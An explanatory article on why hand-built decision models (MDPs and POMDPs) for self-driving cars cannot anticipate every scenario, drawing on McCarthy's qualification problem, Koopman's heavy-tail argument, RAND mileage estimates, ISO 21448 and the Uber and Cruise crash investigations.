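# The limits of hand-built decision models in autonomous systems

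## Hand-built decision models and the claim about their limits

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task in the physical world without a person choosing each of its actions. Self-driving cars, planetary rovers and search-and-rescue robots are the usual examples. Many choose their next action using a decision model, which is a formal description of the system's possible states, its available actions, the results of those actions, and how good or bad those results are. A planning program, or planner, takes the description as input and computes an action. The model is hand-built when human designers, rather than a program trained on data, chose most of its contents.

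Researchers who work with hand-built decision models have claimed that no designer can anticipate every scenario the system will meet. A scenario here is a type of situation, including how it unfolds, that calls for its own course of action. Researchers have also claimed that a model large enough to cover all of those scenarios would take too long to solve, even approximately. If both claims are right, no single hand-built model can guarantee that a machine will behave safely wherever it goes.

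### Between perception and control

The software of a self-driving car usually comes in layers. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings: lane edges, a stopped van thirty metres ahead, a pedestrian near the kerb. Control converts a chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. High-level decisions fall between the two, such as whether to stop behind the van, pull out and pass it, or take another street.

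Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues note in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that autonomous systems increasingly rely on machine learning for safety-critical functions, and perception is the clearest case. A hand-built decision model can still work with learned perception, since it needs only the description that perception produces, not the camera images.

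*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives a small example of what designers write down. An office robot collects mail, fetches coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its model describes each state with six variables, called state factors: the robot's location (five places), the tidiness of the lab (five grades), and four yes-or-no factors for whether mail is waiting, the robot has the mail, someone has asked for coffee, and the robot has the coffee. This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. The designers then add seven actions and three events outside the robot's control, such as new mail arriving, and assign probabilities to the outcomes. For example, a move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time.

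Setting the probabilities takes more judgement than listing the factors. For example, the designer has to decide what happens if mail arrives just as the robot empties the mailbox. Boutilier and colleagues point out that an action and an outside event can have a different effect together than either has alone. If a robot lifts one side of a table, a glass of water on it will spill, and the same happens if something else lifts the other side. If both sides are lifted at once, the water stays in the glass. A designer who has described each event correctly therefore still has to describe the combination.

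The planner cannot account for anything the designers leave off the list. The office robot, for example, has no factor for a locked door. Leaving things out is normal and often deliberate. Boutilier and colleagues write that analysts in operations research (the mathematical study of how to run organisations and their logistics) often hand-craft a model that ignores the features they judge irrelevant.

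### MDPs and POMDPs

If the office robot always knows which state it is in, its model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has four parts:

- a set of states *S*;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function *T*, where *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function *R*, where *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that scores taking action *a* in state *s*. Costs are negative rewards.

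"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. This is a property of the model, not of the world. If a van that stopped two minutes ago is less likely to drive off than one that has just stopped, the designer can restore the assumption by adding a state factor for how long the van has stood there, which makes the set of states larger. The solution of an MDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

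Real sensors make mistakes, and objects such as vans can block their view. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, therefore also includes a set of observations *Ω* and an observation function *O*, where *O*(*o*, *s′*, *a*) is the probability of receiving observation *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*. For example, the office robot's mail sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time in the mailroom and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. Anywhere else, it always reports no mail.

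A system with such sensors cannot be sure of its state, so it keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and observation it computes a new belief *b′* by Bayes' rule, which Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, write in essentially this form:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o, s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\eta}$$

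The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The term in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by η, the total of the numerator over all states *s′*, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Unlike a record of all past actions and observations, the belief doesn't grow with every step, yet it preserves everything in that record that bears on the next choice. A policy for a POMDP therefore assigns actions to beliefs instead of states.

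The best action also depends on how far ahead one counts. The planning horizon is the number of decisions ahead that a planner considers. With *t* decisions left, the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from belief *b* is

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a}\Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, V_{t-1}(b')\Big]$$

where *R*(*b*, *a*) is the reward of action *a* averaged over the belief, *V*₀ is zero, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a task without an end γ has to be below 1, or the total might not be finite. Exact planning means computing a policy that reaches this maximum. Approximate planning may fall short of it, in exchange for less computation.

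In offline planning, the planner computes a policy for every possible belief before the system sets off, so the system only has to look up its action. Online planning happens while the system is running, and the planner computes an action for the current belief alone. The system takes that action, observes, updates its belief and plans again. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, note that autonomous agents often use online computation to do better than they could with offline preparation alone.

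However, a system's situation can change while it plans. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a drone, which is still subject to gravity while it computes and must either use energy to hold its position or deal with having moved. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during each second of planning.

### A car behind a stopped van

In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019), Svegliato, Wray and colleagues built a decision model with four state factors for a self-driving car with an obstacle in its lane. They demonstrated the model as part of a larger system on a prototype car on a real road.

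| State factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Position of the car | obstructed, passing, passing with caution, collision, unobstructed |
| Left lane | open, closed |
| Right lane | open, closed |
| Obstacle | blocking, not blocking |

The model has 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. The car has five actions: stop, edge (creep forward), go, pass, and pass with caution. It starts obstructed and reaches its goal when it is unobstructed. Each step before the goal has a cost of one unit. A collision is a state the car can never leave, so its cost accumulates forever. The designers calculate transition probabilities by multiplying separate probabilities, including the probability that a lane opens or closes and the probability that the obstacle starts or stops blocking.

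The computed policy depends heavily on that last number, the probability that the obstacle will clear the lane. The researchers vary it across three versions of the model, for static obstacles such as a parked car, dynamic ones that stop and go like a garbage truck, and erratic ones such as an animal. The policy is to pass at once when the probability is low, pass with caution when it is moderate, and stop and wait when it is high. None of the forty states represents a cyclist coming up from behind or a police officer waving traffic through.

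In the original model, the car always knows which of the forty states it is in. If the stopped vehicle is instead a tall van that hides the left lane, the problem becomes a POMDP. In this example, the car knows that it is obstructed, the right lane is closed and the van is blocking, but not whether the left lane is open. None of the known facts change during the next two steps unless the car passes. Thirty-eight of the forty states therefore have probability zero, and the belief consists of two numbers, 0.6 that the left lane is open and 0.4 that it is closed. These probabilities and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

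The car edges forward for a better view. Traffic moves in the meantime, so an open lane stays open with probability 0.9 and a closed lane opens with probability 0.3. The sensors report "clear" with probability 0.8 if the lane is open and 0.1 if it is closed, and this time they report "clear".

| Step of the update | Left lane open | Left lane closed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prediction after edging | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66 | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34 |
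| Times the probability of "clear" | 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.528 | 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034 |
| Divided by the total, 0.562 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Whether a 94% belief that the left lane is open is enough to justify pulling out depends on the rewards and the horizon. Suppose passing has a reward of 10 if the lane is open and −200 if it is closed (a finite substitute for the infinite penalty of a collision), while stopping or edging has a reward of −1. With one decision left, passing has an expected reward of about 9.4 − 12.1 = −2.7, which is worse than the −1 for stopping or edging. The car should pass only when its belief that the lane is open exceeds about 95%.

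With two decisions left, a better plan is to edge once more and pass only if the sensors report "clear" again. A second such report has a probability of 0.705 and would raise the belief to 98%, at which point passing is worth 5.94. If the report is different, the car stays put and receives another −1. Without discounting, the expected total is −1 + 0.705 × 5.94 − 0.295, or about 2.9. The benefit of edging comes entirely from the information the car gains, which a planner with a horizon of one cannot take into account. Lauri and colleagues describe the same pattern at an intersection without signals, where a car that first slows down to learn what pedestrians and other drivers intend may get through sooner.

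### The argument in five steps

The car in this example behaves sensibly within its forty states. The argument about the limits of hand-built models concerns situations outside those states.

1. A hand-built model omits some scenarios that the system will meet.
2. Some of the omitted scenarios matter for safety: the action that the planner computes from the model can cause harm there.
3. A complete model, one that represents every scenario alone and in combination, would be too large for exact planning.
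4. Approximate planning on such a model does not restore safety within the time available for a decision.
5. So no single hand-built model can guarantee safety in every scenario.

Justin Svegliato and Shlomo Zilberstein, computer scientists who worked together at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, have stated the main parts of the claim with various co-authors. In the 2019 paper, Svegliato and colleagues cover premises 1 and 2. They write that simplifying assumptions make decision models tractable and feasible to design, and that systems may therefore meet unanticipated scenarios that they cannot resolve "optimally, feasibly, or even safely".

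For premise 3, they argue that the complexity of a naively extended model grows exponentially with the number of exceptions. An exception is a situation that breaks an assumption of the model in use. They call a POMDP that merges route planning with the obstacle models intractable, even for state-of-the-art solvers. The solver they cite there, point-based value iteration, is approximate, so the remark also applies to premise 4.

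*Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Svegliato, Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, states that although experts carefully specify the high-level models, "it is infeasible to guarantee safety across every scenario during operation". UMass Amherst's *Research* page lists the paper with its abstract.

Other researchers have made parts of the argument separately. *Autonomics* (2019), which proposes a new engineering foundation for autonomous systems, lists specifying decisions in unpredictable, evolving environments as the first of three gaps in current methods. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2022), in an article on the same UMass Amherst page, extend premise 1 to all models, which they consider inevitably incomplete, whether "handcrafted or machine acquired".

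Premise 4 is the one stated least explicitly. *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a common kind of approximation, merging states to shrink the model, as a trade-off between policy quality and computation time. A worse policy is not necessarily unsafe, so premise 4 is a stronger claim than the paper's.

The conclusion is worded narrowly in two places. "Guarantee" is a strict standard, which a car that almost never harms anyone could fail to meet. "Single" does not rule out systems that combine several models, such as a main model with exception handlers, which are separate decision procedures that take over when the system detects a possible exception of a particular kind. The 2019 and 2022 papers both go on to propose systems with more than one decision process.

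Premises 1 and 3 are independent of each other. If the designers had an unlimited computer, premise 3 would be false, but the model would still lack any scenario that nobody thought of. If they instead had perfect foresight, they could write down the complete model, but no planner could finish with it in time. Premises 1 and 2 already yield the conclusion for any model that is missing a scenario. Premises 3 and 4 are needed to answer the natural reply that the designers should keep adding scenarios until none is missing.

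In practice the two limits are harder to tell apart. Designers also leave out scenarios they know about, because a smaller model is easier to solve, and Svegliato and colleagues give tractability as one of the two reasons for simplifying. A scenario's absence from a deployed model therefore does not show whether the designers failed to foresee it or left it out to reduce computation.

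## Why designers cannot list every scenario in advance

A decision model can fail to match what happens on the road for four reasons, and listing more scenarios would help with some of them more than others.

### Four kinds of gap

Some omissions are deliberate. The designers of a model for passing parked cars might leave out opening doors, a risk every driver knows about, because one more yes-or-no factor would double the number of states. They can add doors whenever they are willing to accept the extra computation.

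Other scenarios never occur to the designers. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, mentions stop signs that require drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. He has seen them at runway crossings on naval air stations. Any such example is slightly misleading, because a designer who reads it can add it to the model, but the troublesome scenarios are the ones nobody can name yet.

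Designers can also list every relevant state but get the probabilities wrong. In the earlier example of the tall van, the designers set the probability of a "clear" report when the left lane was closed at 0.1. After two "clear" reports, the car's belief that the lane was open was 98%, and passing had an expected reward of 5.94. Suppose that low sun is dazzling the camera and the true probability is 0.3. The first report should then raise the belief from 66% to only 84%. Because traffic moves between reports, the belief should fall to 80% before the second report raises it to about 92%. That is below the 95% required for passing, and the true expected reward of passing is about −7.7, but the car still computes 98% and pulls out.

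Finally, two scenarios that the designers modelled separately can occur together. Suppose a model has one rule for stop signs (stop, then go when the way is clear) and another for people at the roadside (wait for them to cross, then go). Koopman describes a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow", but neither rule produces that behaviour. The ordinary rules are correct when a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, although the scene looks almost the same. A designer with a hundred scenarios would have to check 4,950 pairs for such interactions, before considering groups of three.

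Designers can correct a wrong probability with better data, and a faster computer can let them include what they deliberately left out. The claim that no designer can anticipate everything therefore depends on unforeseen scenarios and combinations.

### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ran into this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic. In 1959 he had proposed a program that would decide what to do by deducing which act it should perform. Such a program needs to know the conditions under which an act succeeds. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Even if more conditions are added until the rule is almost impossible to apply, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements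 not yet stated". In an earlier lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy describes a critic who wants the rule for diesel boats to exclude the case where a hawk drops cow dung onto the exhaust stack. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem.

McCarthy's longer example is a puzzle in the section *Missionaries and Cannibals* of his 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In 1971, Amarel had represented the puzzle with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. This gives at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and eleven crossings lead from 331 to 000.

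McCarthy then imagines giving the puzzle to someone who refuses to play along. This person proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out, and then suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The three numbers cannot express options such as the bridge or hazards such as the leak. A model of a car behind a stopped van can likewise lack both a useful action, such as reversing into a driveway, and a danger, such as a cyclist coming up from behind.

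People solve the puzzle by assuming that nothing is relevant beyond what they have been told and what common sense adds. McCarthy formalized this assumption as circumscription, in which a program conjectures that the only obstacles to using the boat are those it can deduce from the facts it has been given. He stresses that this is a conjecture. Convention makes it safe in a puzzle, but someone who met these six people on a real riverbank would treat it as a hypothesis. If the program is given a new fact, such as that the boat leaks, it withdraws its conclusion.

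Designers make the same conjecture when they choose a decision model's state factors, since the planner then computes as if nothing else could affect the outcome. But this conjecture is harder to withdraw. In the MDPs and POMDPs described earlier, designers fix the set of states before the car sets off, so a fact that no factor can express cannot be added later.

Although a POMDP is designed for uncertainty, its probabilities do not remove the need to list scenarios. McCarthy rejected probabilities as a solution because we usually settle on the normal interpretation, with no bridge and no sea monster, before we set up the range of possibilities to which we would assign them. A car's belief update covers only the states in *S*, so it gives no probability to a situation outside *S*, whatever the evidence. Dividing by η then distributes the full 100% among the listed states, however badly all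 of them fit the sensor data.

The qualification problem is easy to confuse with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. If a program contains only the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position, it cannot deduce that a blue object is still blue after a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that the obvious remedy is to write a separate statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. For the office robot, with seven actions and six state factors, that would mean nearly 42 statements.

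Researchers have largely solved the technical version of the frame problem with a default rule that properties persist unless there is evidence to the contrary. In an MDP, the problem is mostly the effort of writing the model, because the transition function has to specify what happens to every factor anyway. The qualification problem remains, since it concerns factors that are not in the model. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor use "frame problem" more broadly, for the question of how a machine could determine what is relevant if anything might be. This broader problem is closer to the qualification problem.

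McCarthy's examples make a strong case that no list of conditions is complete, but they do not show that an incomplete list is dangerous. A car whose model omitted only sea monsters and falling dung would still drive well. The danger depends on how often the omitted scenarios occur and how much harm they do, which we cannot determine by logic alone.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose that a test fleet logs every situation its model does not cover, and that engineers sort the log into types. The log has 500 entries, and 40 of the types appear exactly once. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next entry will belong to a new type:

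$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}} = \frac{40}{500} = 8\%$$

This works because each entry in the log can be treated as if it had come last. It would then have been new to the engineers only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 500 entries. If the next entry comes from the same source as the first 500, its chance of being new should therefore be about 40 in 500, or 8%.

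The Good–Turing estimate does not require a guess about how many types of situation exist in total, which nobody knows for driving. It assumes that future miles will resemble past ones and that someone notices and logs each odd situation. It also gives all new types equal weight, so a plastic bag counts as much as a collapsed bridge.

### The heavy-tail argument

Here, a distribution has a heavy tail if a very large number of event types, each of them rare, together account for a substantial share of events. Koopman argues that driving may be like this. The example below follows Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, but divides every mileage by 100.

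In one imaginary world, there are 100 types of surprise, and each occurs on average once in a million miles. In another, there are 100,000 types, and each occurs on average once in a billion miles. A car meets an average of one surprise per 10,000 miles in both worlds, so a passenger would notice no difference in how often surprises happen. The probability that a type with rate λ per mile occurs at least once in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−λm). After 10 million miles, this probability is over 99.99% for each type in the first world and about 1% for each type in the second.

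| After 10 million miles | 100 types, each once per million miles | 100,000 types, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises logged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of types seen | over 99.99% | about 1% |
| Types seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | close to 0 | about 99% |
| Unfamiliar surprises from now on | almost certainly none | one per 10,100 miles |

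Suppose the designers add every type they have seen to the model, and every addition works. In the first world, they are finished. In the second, they have added about a thousand types, but the average distance between unfamiliar surprises has risen only from 10,000 miles to 10,100. To cut the rate to a tenth, they would need about 2.3 billion miles of driving. In Koopman's original version, a billion miles of testing raises the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never produce an acceptably safe car.

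It is an open question whether real roads resemble the second world. Koopman's own slide on the subject is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The arithmetic also treats surprises as independent, but a power cut could put every robotaxi in a city in the same unfamiliar situation at once. Some types of surprise would be less rare than others, so designers would learn more from the first few million miles than the second column suggests.

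A more serious question is what should count as one type. A sofa, a ladder and a mattress on the road are different objects, but they form a single scenario if the car should slow down and go round each of them. Suppose the 100,000 types in the second world fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and a single addition to the model covers a whole group. Each group then turns up about once in 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, the designers have seen 63% of the groups, and the interval between unfamiliar surprises has grown to about 27,000 miles.

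The 2018 blog post partly agrees, saying that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations "will help". The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* is more pessimistic, arguing that a world with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, and that rare problems differ so much in kind that fixing one does not fix the others. The construction worker's sign supports that view, because a small change in a familiar scene calls for a different action. The sofa and the mattress are evidence against it. Examples don't settle the disagreement, which is about how many different courses of action the tail requires. A developer could partly answer this by applying the Good–Turing estimate to its own logs.

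Koopman wrote in 2026 that companies in the industry have spent tens of billions of dollars and have realised that there are too many unusual cases to catch them all. He sees their use of remote human assistants as an admission of this. The use of these assistants is reasonable evidence that unfamiliar situations still occur often enough to need people, but it doesn't show whether the number of such situations is falling slowly or hardly at all.

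### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

In 2016, self-driving cars had not driven far enough to provide much data for this discussion. Fortune (2016) quoted Susan Paddock, a statistician at the RAND Corporation, who put the highest autonomous mileage of any developer at about 1.3 million. Paddock and Nidhi Kalra had just calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone.

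Their RAND report took human drivers as the benchmark. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which comes to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *r* be that rate per mile. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the car is no worse, this probability has to fall to 5%:

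$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same distance, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it, without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% either way would require enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years. Injuries require less driving to study. Police and other sources reported 77 per 100 million miles, and at that rate the formula gives only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

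The 400-year figure depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In the same discussion, in December 2025, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that after any software update or change in the surroundings, earlier miles may no longer show how the current car performs.

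By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs robotaxi services in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than 200 times the 2016 record and close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo's total is not directly comparable with RAND's because RAND's distance has to be free of deaths, while Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. RAND's rate also covers all American roads, while Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

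These results are evidence against an overstated version of the argument, in which a car that meets unlisted scenarios must be more dangerous than a person. They come from a complete service, including whatever backup it has, so they cannot show that a hand-built model would do as well by itself. They also do not show that few scenarios remain unseen. In the hypothetical world with 100,000 types, a fleet would have met only about 24% of them after 271 million miles, and would still meet a new type about once every 13,000 miles. The crash rate can be low even when many scenarios are missing from the list, if most surprises do no harm or cautious driving is enough to handle them.

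### Restricting where the system works

Designers can reduce the number of scenarios they must prepare for by restricting the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the system is meant to handle. A shuttle that runs only in daylight on one dry route needs no states for snow or motorway junctions. In a closed warehouse, the operator can also control who enters and what may be left on the floor. If the operator controls everything relevant, the designers may be able to list every scenario for that system.

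Public streets are different because restricting where and when the car drives does not determine who else will be there. Koopman's list of things a driver in a particular city has to know includes chairs that reserve parking spaces, Halloween, road closures for foot races, and students who dash across a busy road from the bus just before classes begin. All of these can occur on a permitted street in permitted weather. In the heavy-tail example, a restriction that excludes half of the 100,000 types would halve the number of surprises, but after 10 million miles the designers would still have seen only about 1% of the remaining types.

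Commercial services also expand. Waymo (2026) announced in late October that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory across five metropolitan areas within about a week. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that each such expansion can make past data less useful for predicting what comes next. Restricting the domain is therefore most effective as a defence when the domain does not grow.

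### Scenario catalogues and ISO 21448

Developers can also collect scenarios systematically from crash reports, road recordings and expert judgement, and run the car through all of them in simulation or on a test track. Unlike road testing, this catalogue lets the team repeat a rare and dangerous situation after each software change, and test combinations of conditions that a fleet might take years to meet.

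Koopman notes in his slides that simulation and track testing each "only tests things you have thought of". In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) connect this limitation with what software testers call the pesticide paradox. If engineers keep fixing bugs until the car passes every test, the car will be free of the bugs those tests can find, but it may still have bugs that appear in slightly different cases. The team would have to keep adding scenarios from outside the catalogue, which again raises the question of how fast new ones appear.

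ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses the problem more directly. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning harm that can occur although no part of the vehicle has broken, for example because a designer's specification was incomplete. The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous:

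| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | keep and enlarge | reduce by changing the design or restricting its use |
| **Unknown** | learn about where possible | reduce by searching for and evaluating new scenarios |

ISO 21448 aims to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not require the unknown hazardous area to be empty, and no test could confirm that it was. Someone who follows the standard can therefore agree that the list of scenarios will never be complete and still hold that a car with a small enough remaining risk should be on the road.

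It is hard to show that the risk is small enough. If surprises have a heavy tail, 10 million miles of searching reveals only about 1% of the unknown types. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes one way to argue that the risk is still acceptable. A developer could monitor the fleet for near misses and odd situations, and respond to each before a similar one causes a loss. This requires only that harmless warnings come before harmful events often enough. The argument would also have to address correlated surprises, where a single cause affects many cars before anyone can respond to the first warning.

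### A catch-all state

The last reply, and the most natural for a POMDP designer, is to add one more state, "other", and give it a small probability, so that unlisted situations no longer have probability zero.

Adding an "other" state does help. Suppose the designers assign it a probability of 0.001, and the sensors then produce a very strange reading that has a probability of 0.00001 in any of the listed states but 0.01 in "other". By Bayes' rule, the belief in "other" rises from 0.1% to about 50%. If the designers have also penalized hasty actions in that state, the planner will choose something cautious, such as slowing down. Without the extra state, the car would have divided all its belief among situations that do not fit the reading.

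Designers who add a catch-all state called "other" still have to specify the rest of the model for it, including its transition probabilities. But the state covers situations as different as a flooded underpass and a street parade, and the car should perhaps back away in one and stay still in the other. Even stopping, a sensible default on most streets, is dangerous on a railway crossing. Whatever numbers the designers choose, the planner's recommendation will only reflect their guess.

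McCarthy noticed the same thing about the rule that a tool works unless something prevents it. Taken literally, he wrote, the rule "conveys no information", since it means only that one can use the tool unless one can't. He kept it anyway because it suggests forming a plan to use the tool. The catch-all state is similarly useful because it prompts caution, even though it doesn't help the planner predict what will happen next.

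He also challenged other researchers to express the sentence "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their favourite formalism. A single "other" state cannot express this. When the belief moves to that state, the car loses track of what it did understand, for example that a van is blocking its lane. The designers could instead add a yes-or-no factor for "something else is wrong", so that the car can represent the van and the unknown problem together. This doubles the forty-state model to eighty states, and the designers must guess how an unspecified problem would change the outcome of every action in each of the original forty.

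Even then, the factor responds only to observations that look strange. A construction worker's hand-held stop sign looks much like any other stop sign, so the sensors detect nothing improbable and the belief that something else is wrong stays close to zero. The car stops, finds the way clear and drives on.

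## What robotaxis met on public roads that their designs did not handle

Koopman's construction worker is a made-up example, but since 2018 investigators and regulators have documented real cases in which an automated car chose a bad action in an unusual situation. These cases help clarify what "not anticipated" means. The designers may never have thought of the situation, or the company may have known about it but its software had no suitable response, failed to recognise it or gave priority to something else.

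### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

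| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | bicycle | stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
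| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds as she walked towards the car's lane, but until the last second and a half, the software did not predict that she would be in it.

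Fortune (2019) quoted the investigation's earlier documents: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." According to the more precise final account, the software could predict from a pedestrian's measured velocity that they would cross mid-block, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, so it could not correctly predict her path this way either.

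The rule for emergencies then delayed braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when only very hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited one second and left the employee to step in, without alerting her. If, after that second, the maximum braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the brakes had reached the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph.

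Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross mid-block. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare employees for such pedestrians, and employees told investigators that they routinely met them while testing. Yet the company's prediction software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Perception, the decision rules and operations all failed, and it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Uber later added mid-block crossing as a possible goal, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four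 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. But that software also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the missing goal.

Volvo built the car with an automatic emergency brake, which Uber switched off to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that the brake might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The brake responds to a person in the car's path and doesn't require a model of why people cross roads. Keeping a simple protection like this switched on makes scenarios that the designers omitted less dangerous.

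### Pulling over with a person under the car

The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi service in San Francisco was closer to a situation nobody had thought of. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

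On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman began to cross at the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the Cruise car, which hit her about three seconds later at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not detected that a wheel was slipping. The woman survived with severe injuries.

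Cruise's designers had assumed that after some kinds of collision the car should leave the traffic lane and stop at the roadside, which is sensible after a minor scrape. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the car's decision to pull over: the software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, registered the impact on the wrong part of the car, and had the car's own position wrong. It had recorded a side impact with nobody underneath, and the car was designed to pull over in that situation. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

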